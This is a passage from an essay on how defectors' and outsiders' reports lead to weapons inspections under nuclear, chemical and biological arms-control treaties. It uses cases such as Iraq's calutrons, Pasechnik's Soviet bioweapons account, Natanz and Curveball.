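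North Korea tested these rules in 1993. Its safeguards agreement had taken effect the year before, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times over about three years. American satellite pictures also showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, that looked like waste stores. The waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

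Hans Blix, still the director general, asked for a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. On 25 February the Board, which had seen the American pictures, declared access essential and urgent and gave the country a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and it reported both findings to the Security Council.

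The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, with China and Pakistan abstaining, and imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it reached an agreement with the United States that postponed the inspection for years. The agreement collapsed before inspectors reached the sites.

In this case the Board acted on the firmer reading of the rules, and the inspectors still did not get in. The evidence was unusually good, combining the agency's own measurements with a government's photographs. An outside report supported by neither would presumably have had less chance of success. The only special inspection usually cited as a success took place in 1992 in Romania, where a new government invited the inspectors to examine what its predecessor had done.

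### Complementary access

The Additional Protocol provides a quicker route, called *complementary access*, in states that have accepted it. According to the NPT Briefing Book, 144 states had a protocol in force at the end of 2025, and 12 had signed one without bringing it into force, including Iran, which signed in December 2003.

Besides its nuclear material, a state with a protocol has to declare every building on each nuclear site, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and plans for the next ten years. The IAEA is not allowed to check all this "mechanistically or systematically", but it can visit to resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete. It normally gives 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already visiting the site for another purpose, two hours is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances.

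Article 5.c applies to a building that the state has never mentioned. The IAEA can specify any location in the country, but its inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, such as soil, water or wipes of dust. They can look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question. Sampling may be enough to detect an enrichment plant, because uranium dust is hard to remove completely. But a workshop that makes centrifuge parts and has never held uranium could produce clean samples, and the inspectors would then have to argue that the question was still unresolved.

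The state has some protection. The IAEA must give its reasons for the visit in writing, which may be a problem if they could identify an informant. It must normally let the state explain the matter before it asks for access, unless it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose. In either case, it cannot draw conclusions until it has heard the explanation. The state can also ask for *managed access*, which limits what inspectors can see to protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. If the state is "unable" to open the specified location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at an adjacent location or by other means. A dishonest government could exploit that exception, but refusing outright would break a binding obligation, however "call upon" is interpreted.

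The IAEA can use complementary access without a request from any government or a vote by the Board. If its analysts believe the technician, it can send inspectors to the address within days. Of the routes in force, this one requires the least help from governments.

### Vanunu and the missing agreement

None of this would have helped Mordechai Vanunu, who wanted to force Israel to open its nuclear programme to inspectors. He had worked for about nine years at Dimona, the centre of that programme, and had taken dozens of photographs inside. The *Sunday Times* in London had nuclear scientists examine his account and published it on 5 October 1986. Israeli agents had already lured him to Rome and abducted him, so inspectors could not have questioned him.

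Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still has not. Its dealings with the IAEA followed an older model, INFCIRC/66, which the NPT Briefing Book also reprints. Under that model, the agency may inspect only material and plants that a state or its suppliers have put under safeguards. Israel had put a small research reactor elsewhere under safeguards, but not Dimona.

Vanunu's report was detailed, and experts thought it credible, but it did not allege a breach of any inspection agreement. A government that adopted the report could not have changed that. The IAEA's General Conference can urge Israel to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, as it did by a narrow vote in 2009, but cannot require it. The Security Council could have ordered an inspection, as it later did in Iraq, but the United States could have vetoed it.

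### The dispute over third-party information

Even where an agreement exists, the accused state may object to the source of the information. In June 2024 Iran's mission in Vienna set out its case in a note about two locations where the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work. The state news agency published it as IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). (Rafael Grossi is the IAEA's director general.)

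Iran called the documents behind the suspicion "false and fabricated". It said they came from Israel, a state outside the treaty that sabotages Iranian sites and threatens to attack them. It also said that its safeguards agreement did not oblige it to answer questions about such documents, and that any access it had given was voluntary.

Forgery is a reasonable worry, because a government with a strong interest in the outcome can also produce convincing documents. Iran's argument that it need not respond to forgeries is weaker, because its response is part of how the IAEA would find out whether the documents are forged. If an accused state could end an inquiry by declaring the evidence false, third-party information would be useless against any state willing to do so.

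Russia has objected more broadly to the IAEA's State-level concept, under which the agency plans inspections by considering a state's nuclear activities as a whole. The agency began doing this in some states in the early 2000s. About a decade later, Russia began to object that the approach would make the agency's judgments subjective and that governments could steer inspectors towards their rivals by handing over intelligence. After consulting its members, the IAEA (2014) replied that the concept applied to all states and worked within the existing legal framework and the scope of each state's agreement. The agency's right to receive such information predates the concept, since its founding statute of 1956 asks members to supply whatever information they think would be helpful.

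The agency's other answer, given in October 2018 by Yukiya Amano, then director general, was that it took no information at face value and assessed what third parties provided together with everything else it had. For example, a 2011 report on Iran drew on material from more than ten member states, the agency's own work and Iran itself. The agency judged the material credible overall because the technical content, the people and organisations named, and the dates were consistent with one another.

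Consistency is a useful test, but a careful forger would also try to be consistent, and several governments may be repeating one original source. A reader's comment under the Arms Control Law post refers to an Associated Press story in which unnamed officials said that 80% of the IAEA's intelligence on Iran came from the United States and its allies. This claim is second-hand and hard to check. It would be compatible with the IAEA's statement that third-party information is a very small part of what it holds, since a small part of the total can still be most of the information in a single case.

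Arms Control Law criticizes the IAEA for refusing to show Iran its evidence about Parchin. The complaint is serious because a state cannot easily rebut a document it has not read. But showing the document can reveal who copied it, and a government that has lost an informant this way may not share anything again. Physical evidence avoids some of this difficulty. Inspectors found uranium particles at one of the two Iranian locations, and the IRNA note suggests sabotage but does not deny that the particles were there.

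In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three locations, and Iran's government again blamed forged Israeli documents. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. The attack probably made other states less willing to answer questions that come from an enemy's intelligence service, though it did not show that any document was false.

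### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection power on paper. Under Article IX, any member state can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) provides the inspectors.

A state with doubts can ask the other state for an explanation before requesting an inspection, but it doesn't have to. It can ask directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, and the other state has ten days to reply. A request for an inspection must give the provisions that the other state may have violated, the circumstances, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. This information can include testimony, so a government can base a request on what a chemist has told it. The government should also supply a site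 diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second of arc (about 30 metres on the ground) if possible. Someone who worked in the building could provide this kind of detail.

The timetable is in a part of the treaty's verification annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the team to the edge. If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they have up to 72 hours more to negotiate. Inspectors must therefore get inside within

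36 + 72 = 108 hours

of landing. With the shortest permitted notice, the accused state has at most five days from the warning to the moment inspectors walk in.

A violator could use that time to clean up, but inspectors can observe some of the activity once they reach the edge of the site. There they can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band 50 metres wide and check vehicles as they leave. They cannot search people or private cars, so someone could carry out a notebook in a pocket. Under managed access, the inspectors and the state negotiate how much the inspectors see inside. The state may protect national security and take account of its constitutional rules on searches, but it may not use either to hide a violation.

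The Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must do so within 12 hours, with the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote against stopping it or abstain. A powerful state that wanted to block an inspection of itself would therefore have to win over 31 other members within 12 hours. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it considers making the accuser pay some of the cost.

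OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member state had requested a challenge inspection, or the related investigation of alleged use, since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW has instead run less formal missions at the request of member states, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Such missions often suit governments better, because a state can ask for help with a poisoning on its own territory without demanding entry to another state's.

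*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites. A request would have forced Syria to let inspectors in or openly break the treaty. It would also have required the coalition to hand over the information behind its suspicion, and inspectors might have found nothing at a site Syria had emptied.

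Disuse has practical effects too. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW which airport or border post its inspectors should use, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for them. The 12-hour notice period depends on states having settled these things in advance.

A more basic problem is that the OPCW's staff cannot act for whistleblowers. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the director-general told governments that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" and that only member states could take decisive action. A chemist who reports a hidden nerve-agent plant to the OPCW therefore still needs a government to take up the case.

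A willing host makes most of this procedure unnecessary. After Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in without any challenge. The OPCW (2026) reports that from March 2025 the inspectors visited 20 locations, collected 19 samples, gathered about 6,000 documents and interviewed experts from the old weapons programme. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over boxes holding more than 50,000 pages. Based on information gathered in 2025, at least two of the locations may be places Syria should have declared.

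### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also lets one member demand an on-site inspection of another, but it restricts the evidence. The request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring network, on technical information the requesting state has collected by its own means, such as satellites or seismometers, or on both. The state must have obtained its information in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, including respect for sovereignty. Several governments had wanted to keep espionage out of the treaty, and the wording largely does so.

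This also excludes whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer reports that her government has set off a small nuclear explosion in a mine. Her account could prompt another government to search its seismic records for that day, but any request for an inspection would have to be based on those records. If the explosion was too small to register, there would be no admissible evidence. The rule may be less harsh than it sounds, because a nuclear test, unlike a hidden laboratory, releases energy that instruments can detect from a great distance.

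Requests are also easier to block than under the chemical treaty. The Executive Council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must approve an inspection, so 22 members can block it by opposing it or abstaining. If the Council approves, the team should arrive within six days of the request. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires each state to choose its points of entry so that inspectors can reach any inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours. The inspection area cannot exceed 1,000 square kilometres.

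None of this applies yet because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The monitoring network already operates, but nobody can yet use it to demand an inspection.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A member that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council, and should include all possible evidence. Members of the Convention promise to cooperate with any investigation that the Council starts, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

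Russia was the first to make such a complaint, in October 2022. It alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal lacked the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto.

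The other route is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987. According to the OPCW, the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention modelled the treaty's own procedures on it. Any UN member can report that someone may have *used* chemical or biological weapons, and the Secretary-General can then send experts without asking the Security Council. But the experts need the host state's agreement to enter. Syria asked for an investigation of an alleged attack in March 2013, and the team still did not reach Damascus until August because the UN and Syria had to negotiate which places it could visit.

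The mechanism does not cover development or production. If a technician discovers that a vaccine plant is secretly growing anthrax, nobody can invoke the mechanism until someone releases the anthrax. Until then, the technician needs a government that is willing to accuse another in the Security Council, and the accused government must not have an ally with a veto. Insiders in biology are in a weaker position than any others under these treaties, and biology is also the field where permitted and prohibited work look most alike.

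### Who has to adopt the report

A private source has no standing under any of these rules, so someone with standing must adopt the report as their own. At the IAEA, the staff can do this. When an Iranian exile group named Natanz in 2002, for example, the agency could ask Iran about it without waiting for another government to complain. Under the other agreements, a state has to adopt the report, and one state is enough to make a request. Nearly 200 states could do so, but the record of the chemical treaty suggests that governments rarely want to.

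A government that adopts a report may also change it. It may remove details that would expose its own sources, add intelligence the informant never had, or wait for a convenient moment to present it. The accused state then responds to the government's version, and may dismiss it as a rival's accusation even if the original report came from an employee who had no interest in the rivalry.

| Route | Who can start it | Information allowed | Who can stop it | Time to access | If the state refuses |
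|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspection | IAEA | Any that shows the state's own information is inadequate | The accused state, in practice | No deadline | The Board can report it to the Security Council; lawyers dispute whether refusal is a breach |
| Complementary access | IAEA | Any that raises a question about the declaration | Nobody by vote | Usually 24 hours' notice | Breach, unless the state is "unable" and offers other means |
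| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member state | Any appropriate information | 31 of 41 Council members, within 12 hours | Inside the site within 108 hours of landing | Breach; members can restrict its rights or refer it to the UN |
| Nuclear-test inspection (not in force) | Any member state | Monitoring data and lawfully obtained technical information | 22 of 51 Council members, by withholding approval | Team arrives within six days of the request | Breach; members can restrict its rights or refer it to the UN |
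| Biological complaint | Any member state | All possible evidence | Any permanent member of the Security Council | No deadline | Breach of the duty to cooperate, if the Council has ordered an investigation |
| Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member state | Reports of use only | The Secretary-General or the host state | Depends on negotiation | Experts stay out and work from evidence gathered elsewhere |

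## Reports that inspections confirmed

Outsiders helped to expose a biological programme in the Soviet Union in 1989 and nuclear programmes in Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2002. Each time, someone with the power to seek access took up the report, and inspectors eventually reached at least some of the sites. The word "confirmed" fits the Soviet case only loosely, because the visitors left without proof and Moscow admitted to the programme later.

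### An engineer leaves Iraq

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but it was difficult to know what to look for. The first team worked there from 14 to 22 May. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes bombed buildings at Tuwaitha that Iraqis had emptied and then wrecked further to conceal evidence. At Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, the team saw an enormous electricity supply and a large number of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said that the plant made transformers, but this did not explain the electricity supply or the cabinets.

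During this visit an Iraqi fled the country and said he was an electrical engineer on a huge project to enrich uranium with magnets. The machines, called calutrons, send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope a little more. The radius of the path grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so the two paths differ by a factor of

√(238/235) ≈ 1.006

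The isotopes land roughly 13 millimetres apart after travelling half a circle with a radius of one metre, about the size of Iraq's larger machines. A plant that works this way needs heavy magnets and a lot of power, and inspectors could look for both.

The United States used calutrons for its first bombs in the 1940s and then abandoned them. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts had discounted the idea that Iraq would choose such a slow method, and most experts expected centrifuges. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors in Iraq, call this a major intelligence error. They add that some specialists still found the calutrons hard to believe in after inspectors had begun to uncover them.

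The older evidence made sense once someone had suggested the right method. Veterans of the wartime American programme studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up and moving large discs that turned out to be parts of the magnets. Davis and Kay write that the engineer's testimony made the puzzle "much easier" to piece together, which seems a fair assessment. The discs and the power supply would have concerned inspectors without his testimony, but he could explain how they were connected.

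His hosts wanted to keep him secret. When the news got out in early June, an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1991), "We didn't want Saddam to know this." The official feared that Iraq would put its remaining nuclear scientists under close watch, which would make it harder for American intelligence to contact them.

Governments passed their intelligence to the IAEA and to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to deal with Iraq's other forbidden weapons. The leaders of the two organisations chose which sites to visit. Accepting such intelligence was new for the IAEA, which Davis and Kay say would probably have refused it before the war.

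On 23 June the second team asked to enter a military camp at Abu Gharaib, where the equipment had gone. The guards refused. The inspectors could photograph boxes through the fence and hear heavy machinery starting up inside. Iraq let them in three days later, after the UN protested, and the camp was empty.

All the earlier visits had given Iraq at least six hours' notice. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at another military compound, at Al Fallujah. The guards again refused to open the gate, but they let some inspectors climb a water tower, and the inspectors saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove some 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired on them, then stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. When the team asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one, and the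 inspectors spent two days establishing that it carried none of the items in the photographs.

On 7 July, about seven weeks after the engineer had fled, Iraq declared its work on calutrons, centrifuges and chemical enrichment. It also admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Tarmiya was running eight of a planned 70 separators when the war began, and Iraq said it had produced some 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%. Davis and Kay estimate that Tarmiya could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year at full capacity, enough for one or two bombs, but they do not know whether Iraq would have reached that output.

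The photographs of the trucks and Iraq's efforts to hide them were enough for inspectors to establish that Iraq was cheating, even though they had not yet examined a calutron.

Other defectors followed. In September, a team went to two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents on the design of an implosion bomb, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for days. A senior Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and even the room. Thorne credits only "intelligence sources", which is consistent with the official's account but does not confirm it.

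### Hussein Kamel's farm

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. The Iraqi government started handing things over before he had spoken to any inspector.

On 20 August, as the UN teams were preparing to leave Iraq, Iraqis took UNSCOM's inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. According to the IAEA, buildings there held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents about every category of weapon, along with tonnes of metal. *Note for the File* (UNSCOM, 1995) records that UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, met Kamel in Amman for about three hours on the evening of 22 August.

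Iraq presumably expected the defector to reveal the documents and wanted to hand them over first, while blaming him for hiding them. A defector this senior can force disclosures just by leaving, because the government has to assume that he will tell everything. A technician's departure has much less of this effect, since the government may not know what he saw.

The disclosures included details of a crash programme to obtain highly enriched uranium for a bomb. In October a British minister told Parliament that the inspectors' latest reports took account of useful information from Kamel (Hansard, 1995). His contribution on biological weapons is harder to judge. In *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, a record of a 1998 meeting, the UN side reminds Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, that until 1995 Iraq had denied having an offensive biological programme. But Iraq had begun, under pressure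 from inspectors, to admit to the programme a few weeks before Kamel left.

According to Democracy Now!, Kamel also claimed in the transcript of his interview that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 war and kept only the engineering details. This was harder to confirm than his accusations, which inspectors could confirm by opening boxes, because they would have had to account for every weapon Iraq had ever made, and the government had destroyed many of them in secret. When *Newsweek* reported the claim early in 2003, a CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", but the search after the invasion found no stockpiles.

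### Pasechnik and the biologists

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In late October 1989, on a trip to France, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Within hours British intelligence had checked who he was and flown him to England.

He described a very large weapons programme that included genetically engineered germs. This would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), officials first treated his information with caution because so little was known about him in the West. But it fit an older suspicion about a 1979 anthrax outbreak that had killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat.

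Pasechnik also could not have known everything about the program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) states that even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. Pasechnik could describe institutes and projects from the inside, but satellite pictures could confirm only that the buildings existed, not their purpose, since a laboratory with fermenters and animal cages might be making vaccines.

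Britain and the United States took up the report quietly. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reconstructs the Soviet side from internal papers. George Bush did not raise the matter when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989. Soviet officials realised that Pasechnik could expose them, and they argued over how much to tell the West about Sverdlovsk. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans, but it backed down after the defence minister objected that this would contradict all the earlier denials.

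On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev what Hoffman calls a very selective account of the programme. James Baker, the American secretary of state, handed his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. In August his talking points for Baker still included "We have no biological weapons."

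The Convention gave nobody a right to inspect, so the three governments had to negotiate reciprocal visits. The first British and American team arrived in January 1991, more than fourteen months after Pasechnik defected.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, who hosted the visitors as first deputy chief of Biopreparat. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he admits that he set out to mislead them. The military refused to open any of its sites. Biopreparat had about forty facilities, roughly a dozen of them wholly devoted to offensive work, and Alibek and his colleagues chose four to show. They included Pasechnik's institute because the visitors would insist on seeing it and the staff had already removed the evidence.

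Alibek's tactics were mostly meant to waste time. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, the directors gave long lectures and hosted even longer lunches, and there was plenty of vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, which worked on bacteria, the director warned that anyone entering certain laboratories might have to stay in quarantine for two weeks. Alibek had already had the place disinfected, so a visitor could have walked through without protective clothing.

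The visitors saw a good deal anyway. At Obolensk, Chris Davis, who led the British group, produced a map and asked to see a particular building. His guide claimed to have lost a key, then said the bulb in the room had failed, then grabbed at Davis's torch. When Davis got some light, he saw dented and pitted walls and said that someone had been using explosives. The guide replied that workmen had made the marks with hammers while fitting the door. The hosts had agreed on a more plausible answer, that the explosions were defensive tests of how germs spread in the air.

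The team toured Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, and saw fermenters far bigger than a Western vaccine company would use. The hosts kept them on the ground floor, below the laboratories that worked on smallpox and Ebola. When they asked to take air samples and smears, Alibek said he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country. He said he could ask for permission but they would have to wait, and they dropped the request. Alibek had feared for months that they would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA, which he believed would have found irrefutable evidence of smallpox. At Pasechnik's old institute, the team found a milling machine that had been too heavy to remove, and the deputy director told them it was for milling salt.

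Alibek's memoir needs some care because he wrote it years later, enjoys his own cunning, and gives dates that are inconsistent. He puts the final banquet a day after the American-led attack on Iraq began, which leaves too little time for four visits of two days each. But he had no obvious reason to invent a story in which he lies to inspectors, and his account of the outcome fits Hoffman's, in which the experts left with even deeper suspicions. Those suspicions were probably right, and so, probably, was Biopreparat's report to its superiors that the visitors could prove nothing.

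The admission came after the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, issued a decree that, according to The Spectator (1993), confirmed the programme had been offensive. As in Romania, a new government was willing to disclose what its predecessor had hidden. But Zilinskas writes that high-level officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling the programme defensive.

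Alibek moved to the United States later in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. (He told RFE/RL, "I did not defect", and said he had left Kazakhstan because of pressure to resume weapons work there.) The two men came from the same organisation, so their accounts were not fully independent and could share its mistakes about the military side. But Alibek had helped to run the whole network, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute, and Alibek could explain which of the civilian stories his own staff had made up.

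### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites. Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, gave a lot of detail for a public accusation. The site at Natanz lay off the old highway from Kashan, near a village called Deh-Zireh, and the cover story was a project to combat desertification. Jafarzadeh named two construction firms and a front company, Kala-Electric, and gave the front company's director and street address in Tehran. He said officials had even turned away the province's deputy governor.

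The other site, near Arak, stood on a river bank and had its own front company. Jafarzadeh called it a heavy-water project. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Such a reactor can also produce plutonium for bombs.

He was less specific about Natanz, and his prepared text did not state what the plant was for. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the next day that the group's officials had called it a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, understood them to mean fuel fabrication, in which workers turn uranium into reactor fuel. Iran was actually building an enrichment plant, which is far more sensitive.

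The mistake was probably honest, since an exile group that wanted to alarm Washington would hardly have chosen the less alarming description. Jafarzadeh said that the builders would finish in about three months and that the technical equipment would go in afterwards, which could explain the mistake. Someone on the site that summer could have known about the contractors, the cover story and the quarrel with the governor without having seen a centrifuge.

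The State Department declined to comment on the day of the press conference because the accusations involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association. Private analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security used the group's "crude geographical information" and a commercial archive to find a satellite image of Natanz taken on 16 September. *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002), published on 12 December, called fuel fabrication unlikely and a gas centrifuge plant the most likely explanation. The analysts relied on confidential sources as well as the imagery.

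The IAEA had worked out the sites' purposes during the autumn, using commercial images and information from member states. The American government adopted the accusation on 13 December. According to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003), a State Department spokesman said that Iran had repeatedly refused the IAEA access, and that a visit by the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, planned for that week, had been postponed to February. Iran denied having any hidden nuclear activities, and in January its foreign minister argued that nobody could conceal such sites.

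Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, six months after the press conference. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003), Iran had by then installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant and was building a commercial plant for more than 50,000. Albright and Hinderstein write in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (2003) that the IAEA described the machines as sophisticated and the result of a large and expensive effort.

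The visit confirmed that the plant existed but did not show that Iran had broken its agreement. Iran had not accepted the IAEA's 1992 request that states report new plants before they start building, so it could argue that it did not have to declare the plant yet. Putting uranium into a centrifuge without telling the IAEA would be a clear violation. Digges (2003) reported in May that inspectors were taking samples. An unnamed IAEA source told Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, that the agency had concluded Iran had already tested some centrifuges with uranium gas at an undisclosed location. In October Iran admitted to such tests at the Kalaye Electric Company, the firm that Jafarzadeh had named as the front for Natanz.

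Even then, the Board took more than two years to reach a formal finding, while governments were deeply divided over the war in Iraq (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*).

### Who found Natanz?

Some analysts, including Jeffrey Lewis in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), think the exiles deserve little credit. Lewis quotes Mark Hibbs, a journalist who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected a centrifuge plant at Natanz for about a year. Hibbs's sources said the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates of both sites about six months earlier, and Lewis notes that ElBaradei confirmed the timing. That would put the briefing before the press conference, by nearly three months according to Gerami and Goldschmidt.

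This part of the argument is strong. American officials had a motive to deny that a small exile group had surprised them, and the director of the CIA insisted in 2004 that the claim was "flat wrong", but ElBaradei had no such motive.

Lewis also believes that someone leaked the information to the NCRI, which then garbled it, but he gives no source for the leak. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* calls it "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence supplied the group, also without evidence. The mistake about Natanz could just as easily have come from an informant among the builders as from a garbled leak. A leak of satellite intelligence would not explain the quarrel with the governor's office, though an intelligence service with its own agents in Iran could have known about that too. It is still unclear whether there was a leak. If there was, the exiles' statement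 and the American briefing may have the same source.

The press conference mattered even if the IAEA already had the coordinates, because private analysts learned from it where to look. Their satellite photographs reached television and made it harder for Iran to put off a visit indefinitely. Journalists soon confused the exiles' role with the analysts'. Digges, for example, credited the exiles with providing the satellite photographs in December. He also quoted a senior UN official who called the group "extremely on the mark in the past". Its later claims were less consistently accurate.

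### What the successful reports had in common

All three sources could name places and gave physical or organisational details that someone else could compare with other evidence. The Iraqi engineer described magnets that needed a power supply inspectors had already seen. The highway Jafarzadeh mentioned led analysts to the right area of desert. Pasechnik's information was the hardest to test from outside because the equipment he described also had innocent uses, and his case remained unproven the longest.

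These reports also had sponsors who could act on them. Access was quickest in Iraq, which had just lost a war and faced a united Security Council, and slowest in the Soviet Union, which could refuse any request. With only three cases, this is no more than a plausible pattern, but the strength of the evidence alone does not explain the difference. Even Iraq declared its enrichment work only after inspectors had photographed the fleeing trucks.

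We can't infer from these cases how often such reports are true. Like Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, they are famous because they succeeded. If outsiders had made thirty equally detailed accusations and twenty-seven had been false, the three described here would look the same. A careful liar would also name a village and a front company, so to find out whether detail separates true reports from false ones, we would have to look at the reports that failed too.

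## Reports that were false or never settled

The most harmful false report was at least as detailed as the true ones. Its source named sites and colleagues, gave dimensions and temperatures, and helped his interviewers build a scale model of a warehouse. UN inspectors visited the warehouse six weeks before the invasion of Iraq and found that the trucks he described could not have driven in.

### Curveball

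Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison or worse at home. After they sent him to a refugee centre, he said he had led a team that equipped trucks to produce germs for weapons. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001 and passed summaries to the Americans, who gave him the code name "Curveball".

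He claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units and that three had begun production, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. He placed them at six sites, with a genuine programme to clean seed for farmers as cover. American analysts found this easy to believe because Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme until 1995, and inspectors had suspected that part of it was mobile. In 1994, acting on an Israeli tip, inspectors stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream", but the trucks were carrying ice cream.

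Curveball had seen much less than his story suggested. Five senior BND officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* that he had visited only one of the six sites, Djerf al-Nadaf near Baghdad, had never seen anyone produce a germ and did not know which germs the trucks were for. He also reported an accident there in 1998 that killed 12 technicians. The Americans understood that he had witnessed it, but the Germans said he had only heard rumours. The officials spoke anonymously after the war and had an interest in blaming the Americans. But David Kay, the former inspector who led the Iraq Survey Group in 2003, read the file and agreed that Curveball had not seen production.

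Translation may explain some of the confusion. The BND interviewed Curveball in a mixture of Arabic, English and eventually German, then wrote summaries in German. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency translated these into English and summarised them again, and CIA artists drew the trucks from his sketches. The head of a British inquiry said the German reports had also left out Curveball's description of trucks that made only a liquid slurry, unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

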